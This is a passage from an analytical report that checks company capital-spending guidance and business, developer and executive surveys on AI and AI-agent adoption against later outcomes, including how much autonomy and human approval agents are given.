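| Company | Start of 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 200 | about 200 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 |

Microsoft gave no dollar forecast for its capital spending in the year to June 2026. In July 2025 it expected spending to grow more slowly than in the year before, but by October it expected faster growth. It spent about $72 billion in the six months to December, roughly 70% more than a year earlier. The other companies will report their full 2026 spending in early 2027.

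### Do companies guess low on purpose?

One explanation for the pattern is that companies start with a figure they are sure to reach, because they would rather raise their guidance than miss it. This would be a mild form of strategic misreporting, and forecasters could easily correct for it by adding a fifth to every opening figure.

Meta's spending in 2023 suggests that companies don't always do this, because if they did, they would spend more than planned even in bad years. Meta first expected to spend $34–39 billion, cut that to $30–33 billion by February 2023, lowered it again during the year and ended up spending $28 billion. Adding a fifth to the February figure would have made the forecast much worse. Extrapolating the previous year's growth would also have made it much worse, since that gave more than $50 billion.

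Confidential surveys are a second test, since a company gains nothing with investors by understating plans they won't see. Yet companies in the Commerce survey also spent well above plan in 1947, 1950 and 1955, when business was improving. An earlier version of Lamont's paper found that companies tended to exceed their plans when current profits were high. Companies can therefore overspend in a boom without having deliberately understated their plans. But Amazon, Alphabet and Meta overshot on very large programmes, which usually fell short in the 1950s.

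Caution may still explain some of the gap. By October 2025 there was little room left for it, since Alphabet's and Meta's ranges were almost exactly right and Amazon's figure was only a few percent low, but most of the error came in earlier forecasts. Microsoft's switch from slower to faster growth looks more like a change of plan than caution. The most likely main cause is that demand for AI computing grew faster than the companies expected. The evidence is thin because the three companies that overshot were responding to the same boom, which makes 2025 closer to one test than to three.

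### From dollars to deployments

Governments can use companies' spending plans to see that a large increase in computing capacity is coming and roughly when. Data centres usually take more than a year to build, so a jump in planned spending gives governments some time to prepare for heavier use of AI. Judging by recent years, the plans are more likely to underestimate the scale of the increase than to overestimate it while the boom lasts.

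Even as a measure of computing capacity, the dollar figures need adjusting. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all four companies buy land and buildings as well as chips. The figures also need adjusting for price changes. In 1981 the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that a planned 4.0% rise in spending for the first quarter of 1982 would be only 2.0% after inflation. Meta said in April 2026 that higher component prices were the main reason it had raised its guidance, which means much of that increase will not buy more computing capacity.

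Capital spending plans don't show which AI systems will use the capacity. A company can use the same servers to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of AI agents on its own research, and it can switch between these uses without changing its capital budget. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft also rent capacity to other firms, whose plans they may not know. A server budget also doesn't show whether an agent running on those servers can move money or change live software without a person's approval. Someone has to ask the businesses that will use the systems about their intended uses and approval rules.

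## Businesses' plans to use AI

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked businesses every two weeks whether they use AI and whether they expect to in the next six months. Statistics Canada and some regional Federal Reserve banks ask similar questions. A regulator would need much more specific questions, but researchers can now compare several years of answers with what businesses went on to do.

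Businesses have usually predicted their use of AI better than a no-change forecast would have, though in the most recent comparisons they mostly guessed too low. They have been much worse at predicting what AI would lead them to do, such as laying off workers, and there they guessed too high.

### The Census Bureau's survey

The bureau asks its AI questions in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) describes the sample as about 1.2 million businesses with employees, divided into six groups. The bureau contacts one group every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire once every 12 weeks. About 16% respond.

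The question about the future begins "do you think this business will be using", so it measures expectations rather than intentions. But businesses can answer only "yes", "no" or "do not know", so Manski's bounds on yes-or-no answers apply.

When the bureau tested the questions in 2023, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and didn't know their company's technical plans. They tended, appropriately, to choose "do not know". Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 10–11% of respondents chose that answer in late 2025. This is fairly reassuring, but an accountant who doesn't know that the marketing team has started using a chatbot could still confidently answer "no".

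Businesses report whether they used AI in the last two weeks, but they predict whether they will use it at any time in the next six months. A firm that tries AI for a month and then stops could correctly answer yes to the prediction question and no when the bureau next asks about use. The mismatch makes expected use look slightly too high.

### How close the expectations came

Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared the share of businesses expecting to use AI with the share using it six months later. The two shares were within 2 percentage points of each other on average, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, but accuracy varied greatly between industries. Businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the expected rate.

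An error of 2 points is large when few businesses use AI. In February 2024, 5.4% of businesses used it and about 6.6% expected to by early autumn. Allen's figures imply that about 5.7% were using it that September, so the expectation was 0.9 points too high. A forecast of no change would have been off by only 0.3 points. The news site TechInformed gives a similar example. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%.

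Expectations were more useful once adoption sped up. At the start of 2025, about 9% of businesses planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many were using it.

The latest full comparison starts with firms' plans from November 2025 to January 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in that period and 22% expected to within six months. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the bureau's national figures for each survey since then, and the six surveys from May to July 2026 average 21.1%. The expectation was about 1 percentage point too high, whereas a no-change forecast would have been about 3 points too low. The relative absolute error is therefore about 0.3, lower than in any of the car surveys.

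Extrapolating past growth would also have worked fairly well. Use had grown by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. Adding half of those points to 18% gives about 20%, which is as close as the survey came. Applying the same percentage growth instead gives about 23%, which is less accurate. The survey did at least as well as the trend, but it would have added little for someone who already had the figures for past use.

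Businesses may since have begun to underestimate their future use of AI. In surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. By early October, six months after the April responses, 24.6% were using AI, above the highest of those expectations.

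TechInformed reports that finance and professional services firms had already underestimated their growth in AI use in late 2025. However, some of the variation between industries is probably noise. Nathan Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts the standard errors for individual sectors at about 1 to 3 percentage points. Finance firms expected growth of only about 3 points over those six months, so chance alone could produce an error nearly as large as the predicted change.

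### A change of pace that showed up early

The survey has given one clear early signal. Goldschlag found that the share of businesses expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while the share already using it stayed on its earlier trend. Actual use began to rise faster too at the beginning of 2025, a change that extrapolating past use could not have predicted.

The warning came about five months ahead, but confirming it would have taken part of that time. Goldschlag identified the turn in hindsight, using the whole series. Someone following the survey in August 2024 would have needed several more two-week readings to tell a lasting rise from a random one. If that took two months, about three months of warning would have remained.

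It is also only one change of direction, and these data have shown misleading ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a chart by the investment firm Apollo that showed AI use at companies with at least 250 employees falling from about 14% to 12% in the summer of 2025. By October 2026, under a broader question, about 40% of those companies said they used AI, up from about 30% in February. By Allen's figures, such companies supply only about 2% of responses (roughly 440 out of 20,000), so the measured share using AI can easily move by a point or two without any real change.

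### What a few words did to the figures

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about AI used "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one.

Measured AI use rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November. That increase of about 7 points was nearly twice the growth of the whole previous year. Allen found that reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing but by 47% in professional services, where a larger share of AI-using firms were already using it in the work they sold.

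Businesses' expectations from the summer of 2025 cannot be checked against the following winter's adoption figures, because the wording of the survey question changed in between. Comparing the two would suggest that businesses had badly underestimated their adoption of AI, when most of the difference came from the new wording.

The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order on "Super Intelligence". The questionnaire now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. Willison wondered whether this would confuse respondents, but it seems to have made little difference so far. Kent Applied shows national use at 24.6% in the last survey before the change and at 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

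Whether a survey counts firms or workers affects its results about as much as the wording of its questions. The 18% of firms that used AI at the turn of 2026 employed 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to use it. Allen cites higher figures from two other surveys. In a survey of executives, 78% of the workforce was at firms that had adopted AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI, which produces text or images, for their jobs. Plans reported in one survey therefore can't be checked against use reported in another.

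### Canada

Statistics Canada asks businesses about their plans in the summer and their past use in the spring. In the summer of 2024, 10.6% of businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or deliver services over the next 12 months. The following spring, 12.2% said they had used it in the past 12 months. *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) put planned use at 14.5% that summer. *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 19.2% had used it by the next spring's survey.

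Businesses' plans understated later AI use by 1.6 percentage points in the first year and 4.7 in the second. They were still more accurate than a forecast of no change, which would have been too low by 6.1 points and then 7.0. But use had doubled from 6.1% to 12.2% in the year before the second set of plans, and adding another 6.1 points would have given 18.3%, much closer to the actual 19.2% than the 14.5% implied by the plans.

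The plans and the reports cover different 12-month periods, which overlap by only about nine months. Businesses that answered in July 2025 were looking ahead to July 2026, while those that answered in April 2026 were looking back to April 2025. Since AI use was rising quickly, asking again in July 2026 would probably have produced a figure above 19.2%, so the plans probably underestimated AI use by more than this comparison shows.

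Industries differed a great deal.

| Industry | Planned, summer 2025 | Had used, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Wholesale trade | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Construction | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 26.3% | 32.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 31.5% | 40.4% |
| Information and culture | 38.6% | 42.3% |

Businesses' plans predicted later AI use almost exactly in the industries that use AI least, but underestimated it in those that use it most. One plausible reason is that a builder with no need for AI in July will probably still have none the following spring, while a financial firm that says it doesn't plan to use AI may just not have got round to it yet.

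The close matches may be partly luck, though. In wholesale trade, the share of businesses planning to use AI fell from 12.2% in 2024 to 7.8% in 2025, while in construction it rose from 3.2% to 9.2%. Such large changes in a year suggest that the figures for single industries are noisy, as expected with about 9,500 responses spread over 16 industries.

About 31% of professional services firms had used AI in the year to spring 2025, but that summer only 26.3% planned to use it in the year ahead. Use then rose slightly, to 32.4%, so a no-change forecast was much more accurate than the plans. Some firms may have meant to stop and didn't, or some respondents may have taken a "plan" to mean something new and left out tools they already had.

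### The businesses that weren't sure

In the summer of 2025, 14.5% of Canadian businesses planned to use AI, and another 18.9% were uncertain whether they would. A forecast of AI use depends heavily on how many of the uncertain businesses the forecaster counts as users. Counting all of them gives 33.4%, far above the 19.2% that later used AI, and counting none of them gives 14.5%, which is too low.

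A simple compromise is to leave out the uncertain businesses and calculate the share among those that answered yes or no. This assumes that the uncertain businesses will turn out like the rest. It gives 17.9% for 2025, an error of 1.3 points instead of 4.7, and 12.9% for 2024, an error of 0.7 points instead of 1.6. Two years are not enough to make this a rule, but uncertain answers evidently shouldn't count as "no".

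The extra users may also have all come from the businesses that said no, with none from the uncertain group. If every business with a plan carried it out, the extra 4.7 points could be a quarter of the uncertain businesses or 7% of those that had said no. Statistics Canada surveys a new sample each time, so the published figures can't show which group the extra users came from.

Businesses that said they had no plan to use AI may not have been firmly decided either. In the summer of 2025, about 52% of all Canadian businesses said they had no plan because AI wasn't relevant to what they sold. The next spring, 40% said AI wasn't relevant to them. The two questions were worded differently, which may explain some of the drop, but the drop also fits with businesses finding uses they hadn't foreseen.

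### New York firms' plans

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys firms in New York and northern New Jersey each August. It reported in *AI and the Labor Market* (2024) that 32% of service firms planned to use AI in the next six months. A year later, 40% said they had used it and 44% planned to, according to *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025). By August 2026, 61% were using it, according to *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

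The next table puts these results beside those from the Census Bureau and Canada. The last column is the relative absolute error.

| Survey | Already used AI | Planned or expected to | Later used it | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | about 5.7% | about 3 |
| US Census Bureau, turn of 2026 | 18% | 22% | 21% | about 0.3 |
| Canada, 2024 | 6.1% | 10.6% | 12.2% | 0.26 |
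| Canada, 2025 | 12.2% | 14.5% | 19.2% | 0.67 |
| New York service firms, 2024 | 25% | 32% | 40% | 0.53 |
| New York service firms, 2025 | 40% | 44% | 61% | 0.81 |
| New York manufacturers, 2024 | 16% | 16% | 26% | 1.00 |
| New York manufacturers, 2025 | 26% | about 33% | 51% | about 0.7 |

Every Canadian and New York group used AI more than it had planned to. Correcting for the previous round's error would have made the New York service firms' plans more accurate, but still much too low. Their plans were 8 points too low in 2024, and adding 8 points to the 44% planned for the next year gives 52%, while actual use was 61%. Repeating the previous year's growth gives 55%, which is closer, and this method was also better in Canada. It would have been slightly more accurate than the New York manufacturers' plans for 2025 as well.

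The New York comparison has a worse timing problem than the Canadian one. Plans made in August cover the months to February, but the next August's question about use covers only the months since February. The periods don't overlap, so the later figure includes up to six months of adoption that the bank hadn't asked firms to predict. The bank also broadened its question, from AI that helped "produce goods or services" in 2024 to AI in the "business process" in 2025, which probably raised the 40%. This change can't explain the 17-point miss the following year, when the question was roughly the same.

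The 2024 results suggest another reason for the low forecasts. Only about three-quarters of the firms using AI planned to use it in the next six months. If the same was true of service firms, about 6% of all service firms were using AI without planning to continue. Assuming they would all continue would have raised the forecast from 32% to 38%, close to the 40% that followed. Some of these firms may have been ending a trial, but use was growing so fast that it seems unlikely many stopped for good.

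### Too few adoptions, too many layoffs

The New York Fed also asks firms how AI will change their workforce. On this question, the service firms' forecasts erred in the opposite direction. In the table, the reports are shares of firms using AI, and the 2024 expectations are shares of firms planning to use it.

| Change because of AI | Expected, 2024 | Reported, 2025 | Expected, 2025 | Reported, 2026 |
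|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay off workers | 12% | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| Hire fewer workers | not asked | 12% | nearly a quarter | 15% |
| Hire more workers | 19% | 11% | 10–15% | 13% |
| Retrain workers | 53% | just over a third | nearly half | just over a third |

A no-change forecast would have predicted layoffs better than the firms' own expectations did in both years. In 2025, it would have been 1%, 3 points too low, while the firms' expectation was 9 points too high.

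The gap in timing matters more for layoffs than for adoption. A firm that started using AI in October is probably still using it in August, but a firm that laid people off in October has no reason to report it in August, because the question covers only the past six months. So the bank may have missed some of the layoffs that firms had predicted.

National figures suggest that the New York question didn't miss many businesses where AI reduced employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports two sets of extra questions that the Census Bureau asked about the previous six months. In winter 2023–24, 2.6% of businesses said AI had reduced their employment, and in winter 2025–26, 2.0% did. The later survey covers autumn 2025, which the New York question skips, but it surveyed businesses across the country.

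Firms underestimate how soon they will use AI and overestimate how soon they will lay people off, most likely because it is easier to start using AI than to lay people off because of it. Three-quarters of New York service firms described their investment in AI in 2026 as minimal to modest, which could mean they used only free tools. At the median service firm using AI, 17% of workers used it. A firm can become a user without anyone having planned it, because a few employees tried something useful. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers sometimes use AI for their tasks even when the firm has not formally adopted it.

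AI causes layoffs only if it does the work well enough, managers reorganise the remaining jobs, and someone decides to dismiss people. A delay at any of these steps postpones the layoffs. Firms also have milder options, such as hiring fewer people.

Juster's equation for car buyers shows how both errors can arise in the same survey. Suppose that 95% of the service firms planning to use AI did so, along with 34% of the others. If 44% of firms planned to use it, 61% would end up doing so. Now suppose that 20% of the firms expecting layoffs made them, along with 2% of the others. If 13% of firms expected layoffs, about 4% would make them. These conversion rates are invented, but the totals they produce match the New York results. AI use exceeds the plans because the firms that adopt it without planning to outnumber those that don't follow through. Layoffs fall short of expectations because most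 of the expected ones never happen and few firms make unexpected ones.

Executives' worry or enthusiasm about AI could also inflate their forecasts of layoffs. But that can't fully explain the errors, because firms also overestimated how much they would retrain workers, and retraining is neither frightening nor controversial. Firms may expect to reorganise around AI faster than they can.

Highfill and Samuels found a similarly weak link over a longer period. They compared the reasons businesses gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. In industries where automating labour was a common reason, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount relative to other industries. But industry data are too coarse to show whether individual firms got what they wanted.

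Executives still expect larger effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment at their own firm over the past three years, but the executives predicted on average that AI would cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Employees predicted a rise of 0.5%. The New York results are a reason to doubt the executives' timing, but they are weak evidence about the long run, since AI is changing quickly and firms may carry out delayed plans later.

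For early warning, AI adoption is more worrying than staff cuts. Firms will probably switch on new features and widen AI agents' permissions more than they say they plan to, because these steps are more like starting to use a chatbot than like dismissing staff.

### The Richmond comparison

In June 2024, 16% of firms surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had automated tasks with AI in the past two years, and 45% expected to do so by 2026. In *Firms and Artificial Intelligence*, Kosakow and Waddell (2026) compare that expectation with December 2025, when 56% of firms used AI in their operations. They conclude that the firms' expectations were generally accurate, but warn that the questions and the sample had changed.

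That verdict depends heavily on which later figure is used. The 2024 question was about automating tasks that employees used to do, but a firm can use AI in its operations without automating anything. In December 2025, about 40% of the firms said they used AI to automate repetitive tasks, which is closer to the original question and slightly below the 45% expected. But Ngo and Waddell (2026), in *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District*, report that 83% of just over 250 firms used AI in a business operation in June 2026, so 45% looks far too low if "by 2026" meant "at some point in 2026".

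The forecast could be a little too high, about right or much too low, depending on which of the three figures it is compared with. Still, firms foresaw a large increase 18 months ahead, when few of them had automated anything with AI. A forecast of no change, at 16%, would have been badly wrong against any of the three.

### Matching totals, unknown firms

Almost all of these comparisons are between totals and, as with capital spending, the totals can match even when individual firms' predictions were wrong. In Canadian construction, all of the 9.2% of businesses that planned to use AI may have done so, or half of them may have dropped their plans while an equal number of other businesses started using AI without having planned to.

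The Census Bureau is in a better position to find out, because it surveys the same businesses every 12 weeks. Two rounds after stating an expectation, a business has had 24 weeks to act on it, nearly the full six months. Linking the answers would show what share of each group ("yes", "no" and "do not know") went on to use AI. This would work only for firms that respond both times, and with a response rate of about 16%, those firms may be unusual.

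Even a perfect prediction of which firms will use AI would omit most of what makes a use risky. A firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot and a firm that uses AI to approve loans would both answer "yes" to a question about AI use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

Statistics Canada's survey is a little more informative about risk because it covers types of AI. In the summer of 2025, 13.1% of the businesses planning to use AI, or about 1.9% of all businesses, intended to use it in decision-making systems. By the next spring, about 2.6% of all businesses had done so. Stated plans therefore underestimated use again, this time for a use that sounds more consequential than marketing. But a decision-making system might be used to decide which customers get credit or only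 how many boxes to order, and Statistics Canada doesn't ask whether a person has to approve its decisions.

One firm in the New York Fed's 2026 survey used AI to handle accounts payable and receivable, with a person overseeing the work. If the firm stopped having anyone check the payments, it would still report in the following August's survey that it uses AI.

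## Developers' and executives' plans to use AI agents

Surveys about AI agents should be more useful for early warning than general questions about AI use, but private companies run most of them, and these companies sell products and services that become more valuable as agents spread. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, sells advertising, data for AI developers and a product that supplies company knowledge to AI systems. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, advises companies on AI. Gartner sells research and advice to technology buyers.

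Developers adopted agents faster than they had planned, while large companies deployed them more slowly than their many pilot projects suggested. Neither result shows how closely people supervise the agents.

### Developers who had no plan

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work, and another 17% didn't but planned to. Stack Overflow asked a smaller group the same question in late April 2026, and 59% of them were using agents (*Agents on a leash*).

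If every user had continued and every planner had started, 48% would have been using agents. That forecast was 11 points too low, but a no-change forecast would have been 28 points too low. The ratio of these errors, the relative absolute error, is about 0.4, which is within the range for the Canadian and New York business surveys. The question had no deadline, so as of April some planners may still have been waiting to start.

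The missing 11 points must come either from people who had no plan to use agents or from a change in who answered. About 52% of the 2025 respondents had no plan. If the two samples are comparable, at least a fifth of that group started using agents within a year. If only half of the people who planned to use agents did so, the share rises to almost two-fifths.

The 52% combines two of the original answer options. About 14% of respondents said they used AI only in "copilot/autocomplete mode", in which the AI suggests code and the programmer accepts or rejects it. Another 38% said they didn't use agents and didn't plan to.

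Stack Overflow's 2026 chart relabels these groups and seems to have swapped them. For 2025, it shows 37% using AI tools that aren't autonomous and 14% using no AI at all. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the 2025 survey, in which about 22% said they didn't use AI tools in their development work. The original answers show only that 52% had no plan to use agents in 2025 and that 37% neither used agents nor planned to in 2026. They don't support the chart's implication that most new agent users had previously used simpler AI tools, whose share falls from 37% to 16% in the chart.

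### Real adoption or a different sample?

About 49,000 people took part in the 2025 survey, and 31,877 of them answered the question about agents. Only 1,100 took part in the April 2026 survey. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so the small sample alone can't explain an 11-point gap.

But neither sample was random. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part in the annual survey, which Stack Overflow promotes mainly through its own website, blog and email list. A short survey about agents could easily attract people who use them. If the true share in April was 48%, agent users would have had to be about one and a half times as likely as everyone else to respond to produce a figure of 59%. That seems quite possible. For a difference in response rates to explain the entire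 rise from 31%, they would have had to be more than three times as likely to respond, which is much harder to believe.

A different mix of jobs doesn't explain the gap. In 2025, 32% of professional developers used agents and another 17% planned to. In April 2026, 59% of full-stack developers, who write both the visible and the behind-the-scenes parts of a program, used agents, the same share as in the whole sample.

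There is also little sign that the later sample contained more AI enthusiasts in general. About 79% of the 2025 respondents used some kind of AI tool, compared with 75–79% in April 2026, depending on how many of the people planning to use agents already used other AI. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the new agent users were already using AI in some form.

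Larger surveys later in the year also found heavy use. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), based on more than 30,000 people, reports that 66% of those who used AI used coding agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used them weekly between May and July. JetBrains sells programming tools, including agents, but it weighted its sample of over 15,000 to represent developers worldwide and to correct for respondents' familiarity with its products. In Stack Overflow's April survey, only 50% used agents at least weekly. Three months of growth can hardly explain a 40-point difference, so the two companies must have reached different people or counted different tools.

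People without plans therefore probably account for a good part of the missing 11 points. Many of them may have started using agents without deciding to. A programmer whose usual tool gained agent features could go from "no plan" to "daily user" by installing an update. In the 2025 survey, "copilot" appeared in an answer option for people who did *not* use agents. By April 2026, GitHub Copilot was the most popular agent among developers who used only one.

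By April 2026, only 4% of respondents were planning to start using agents. A forecast based on that answer would predict almost no further growth. That may be right for the number of users, but existing users can still give their agents more freedom, which the question about plans doesn't measure.

### Large companies' pilots

Stack Overflow's April survey also covered executives, and 71% of the senior executives said they used agents. But every percentage for that group is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that only 14 or 28 of them answered.

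Every quarter, KPMG surveys leaders of American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion about what their companies are doing with agents.

| Survey | Companies deploying agents | KPMG's description |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 12% | have deployed agents |
| Early 2025 | 11% | deploying agents |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 33% | have deployed at least some agents |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% | have deployed at least some agents |
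| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 26% | agent deployment |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54% | actively deploying agents |
| Second quarter of 2026 | above 50% | agent deployment |

KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* for late 2024 reported that 12% of companies had deployed AI agents, 37% were piloting them and 51% were exploring their use. Since every company surveyed was at least exploring agents, interest in them couldn't help predict which companies would go on to deploy them.

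Pilots were a better signal of deployment. KPMG (2025) reported that they rose to 65% in early 2025 while deployment stayed flat. Deployment tripled in the following quarter, according to HRO Today, and KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) put it at 42% by September. Tracking pilots would have given about three months' warning of the jump, minus the time KPMG took to publish.

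The number of pilots was a poor guide to how far deployment would go, though. If every pilot in early 2025 had led to deployment, 76% of companies would have had agents in use, but a year later 54% did. Companies may start pilots without planning to go further, so the gap doesn't show that they abandoned their plans. Predicting deployment from pilots requires a separate estimate of the share of pilots that lead to deployment, which can't be calculated from KPMG's published totals.

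Developers used agents more than they had planned to, whereas companies deployed them less than their pilots suggested. The likely reason, similar to the one for New York firms' forecasts of AI use and layoffs, is that a programmer can start using an agent alone, but a large company has to get its agent past security reviews, budget holders and the people who run its older systems. In late 2025, 65% of the leaders told KPMG that the complexity of agent systems was the biggest barrier.

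### A fall that may not have happened

The drop from 42% to 26% at the end of 2025 is odd, because a company that has deployed "at least some agents" doesn't usually remove them all within three months. In KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), an executive at the firm said leaders had adopted "more sophisticated definitions of what constitutes a true agent". On this view, companies kept the same software but stopped calling some of it an agent.

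That could explain the fall but not the rise that followed. KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) reports that the share more than doubled to 54% in the next quarter. Either companies deployed agents extremely quickly, their definitions loosened again, or different companies answered the survey.

Other answers point to the last of these. Average planned spending on AI over the next 12 months rose from $124 million to $207 million between the same two surveys. The share of companies that had changed their entry-level hiring because of agents had jumped from 18% to 64% in the quarter before. Companies rarely change that fast. The samples were also small, at 237 leaders in early 2026 and 204 in the next survey (KPMG, 2026). For late 2025, KPMG reports a sample of 130 in its text but 305 in its data tables.

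The quarterly changes are therefore unreliable, but the rise from about a tenth to about half over the whole period is too large to dismiss. The rise also seems to have lasted, since KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) still found more than half of companies deploying agents. The March 2026 release dates the 33% figure to the second quarter of 2024, which is a year too early.

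KPMG published the fall even though it had no obvious commercial reason to. But it told readers that the lower figure didn't match what it saw among leading companies, and it gave no similar caution about the rise to 54%.

### What counts as using agents

KPMG's worldwide survey, *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), classes 11% of companies as "AI leaders", meaning that they have spread AI across the business, get measurable value from it, and run it across workflows in a coordinated way. This headline figure is not a deployment rate, so it can't be compared directly with the American 54%. A company could have hundreds of agents at work and still not be a leader, for example because it can't show that they produce measurable value. KPMG seems to apply the test loosely, since only 82% of its leaders report meaningful business value.

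The same survey asked 2,110 executives in 20 countries how far their organisations had got with agents. Adding up the answers, starting with the most advanced, shows that the share counted as adopters depends heavily on which answers are included.

| What counts as using agents | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Coordinating several agents across workflows | 9% |
| The above, or developing or introducing systems of several agents | 26% |
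| The above, or scaling agents across several functions | 44% |
| The above, or deploying agents | 58% |
| The above, or piloting agents | 75% |
| The above, or exploring the possibility | 97% |

A newspaper could truthfully report almost any of these figures as the share of organisations "adopting AI agents". Even the 58% is slightly doubtful, because an organisation still developing a multi-agent system may have nothing in use yet.

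These rows differ only in the stage an organisation has reached, but the definition of an agent matters just as much. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, all at organisations with at least 250 employees. Three-quarters were piloting or deploying some form of AI agent, or had already deployed one. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defines as goal-driven tools that don't need human oversight.

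The gap is wider than it looks, because the 15% includes managers who were only considering autonomous agents, while the 75% excludes those who hadn't begun a pilot. So at least 60% of the managers had at least begun a pilot of some kind of agent but weren't considering one that works without oversight. A regulator who took the 75% as a warning of unsupervised agents would have been wrong about most of those organisations, at least in 2025.

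In 2025, Stack Overflow defined agents for its respondents as autonomous software that can operate "with minimal to no direct human intervention". Yet in April 2026, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Many people who said they used agents were evidently supervising them. That is consistent with the definition, which describes what the software can do, but it means the share of people using agents is a poor guide to how many agents run unattended.

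### Asking about autonomy directly

Questions about approval help separate supervised agents from unsupervised ones. In the April 2026 survey, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval. The other 40% may include people who had no firm rule, so up to 40% allowed such changes at least some of the time. Up to 37% let agents run entirely on autopilot more often than "rarely". These last two groups probably overlap heavily, but they aren't the same, because an agent might run all night on a copy of the code that nobody else uses, or work in short supervised sessions with permission to change a live server.

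Access to live systems is also worth asking about separately. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey asked developers which tasks they already did with AI or planned to within three to five years. It reported that 76% had no plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring, which means putting software into service and keeping it running. But that percentage leaves out developers who were willing to use AI for all the listed tasks. The published counts imply that about 10% of those who answered already used AI for deployment and monitoring, 25% planned to, and 65% had no plan to.

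In the full 2026 survey, 20% of the developers who worked with AI used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. The wording is a little broader, and the percentage leaves out people who don't use AI, so use may have less than doubled, but the direction still fits developers' stated plans. This is one of the few cases in which developers were asked in advance about a use with obvious risks, and their answers gave a reasonable idea of what was coming.

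The answer options in a survey can change the apparent level of trust in AI even more than the definition of an agent changes the apparent level of use. In 2025, a third of developers said they trusted the accuracy of AI tools. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) puts trust at 87%, but respondents could now say that they trusted AI only for low-risk tasks or only when they could easily check the output. Just 7% chose the answer most relevant to unattended use, that they trusted AI for many tasks, including important decisions.

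The most direct question to companies about future autonomy comes from VentureBeat, a technology news publisher that polls its readers. It asked whether organisations let automated tests approve changes to live systems without human review. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that, among organisations with autonomous agents, 32% already allowed this in August 2026 for some low-risk agents or changes, 24% were building towards it within a year, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

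A month earlier, the first two groups together had made up 75% of such organisations, not 56%, and only 20% had expected to keep human review. VentureBeat recruited new volunteers for each survey, and the August sample of 140 included more people with the final say over AI purchases. That can't explain the decline, because the share fell even more among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, but other differences between the samples might.

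If the change was real, a fifth of all organisations can change their plans for autonomy within a month, which breaks Armstrong's condition that new information is unlikely to change the plan. Organisations had bad news to react to, since 61% of those that tested AI before release had, in the previous year, seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that reached customers.

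KPMG's results show a similar swing. In late 2025, 27% of leaders expected people mainly to manage and direct agents over the next two to three years, while 46% expected agents to take the lead on some projects. One quarter later, 57% expected people to manage and direct agents. Some of the change may again be due to different companies answering, but an expectation that doubles in three months is a weak basis for planning. Rules already in force may be more informative. The share of companies requiring a person to validate agents' output rose from 22% in early 2025 to 63% a year later.

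These answers all suggest that companies and developers became more careful as they used agents more. That is good news, but it makes forecasting harder, because the number of agents and the freedom each one has can move in opposite directions. If use grows, a survey that measures only use will suggest that risk has grown too, even if tighter supervision has reduced it.

### OpenClaw

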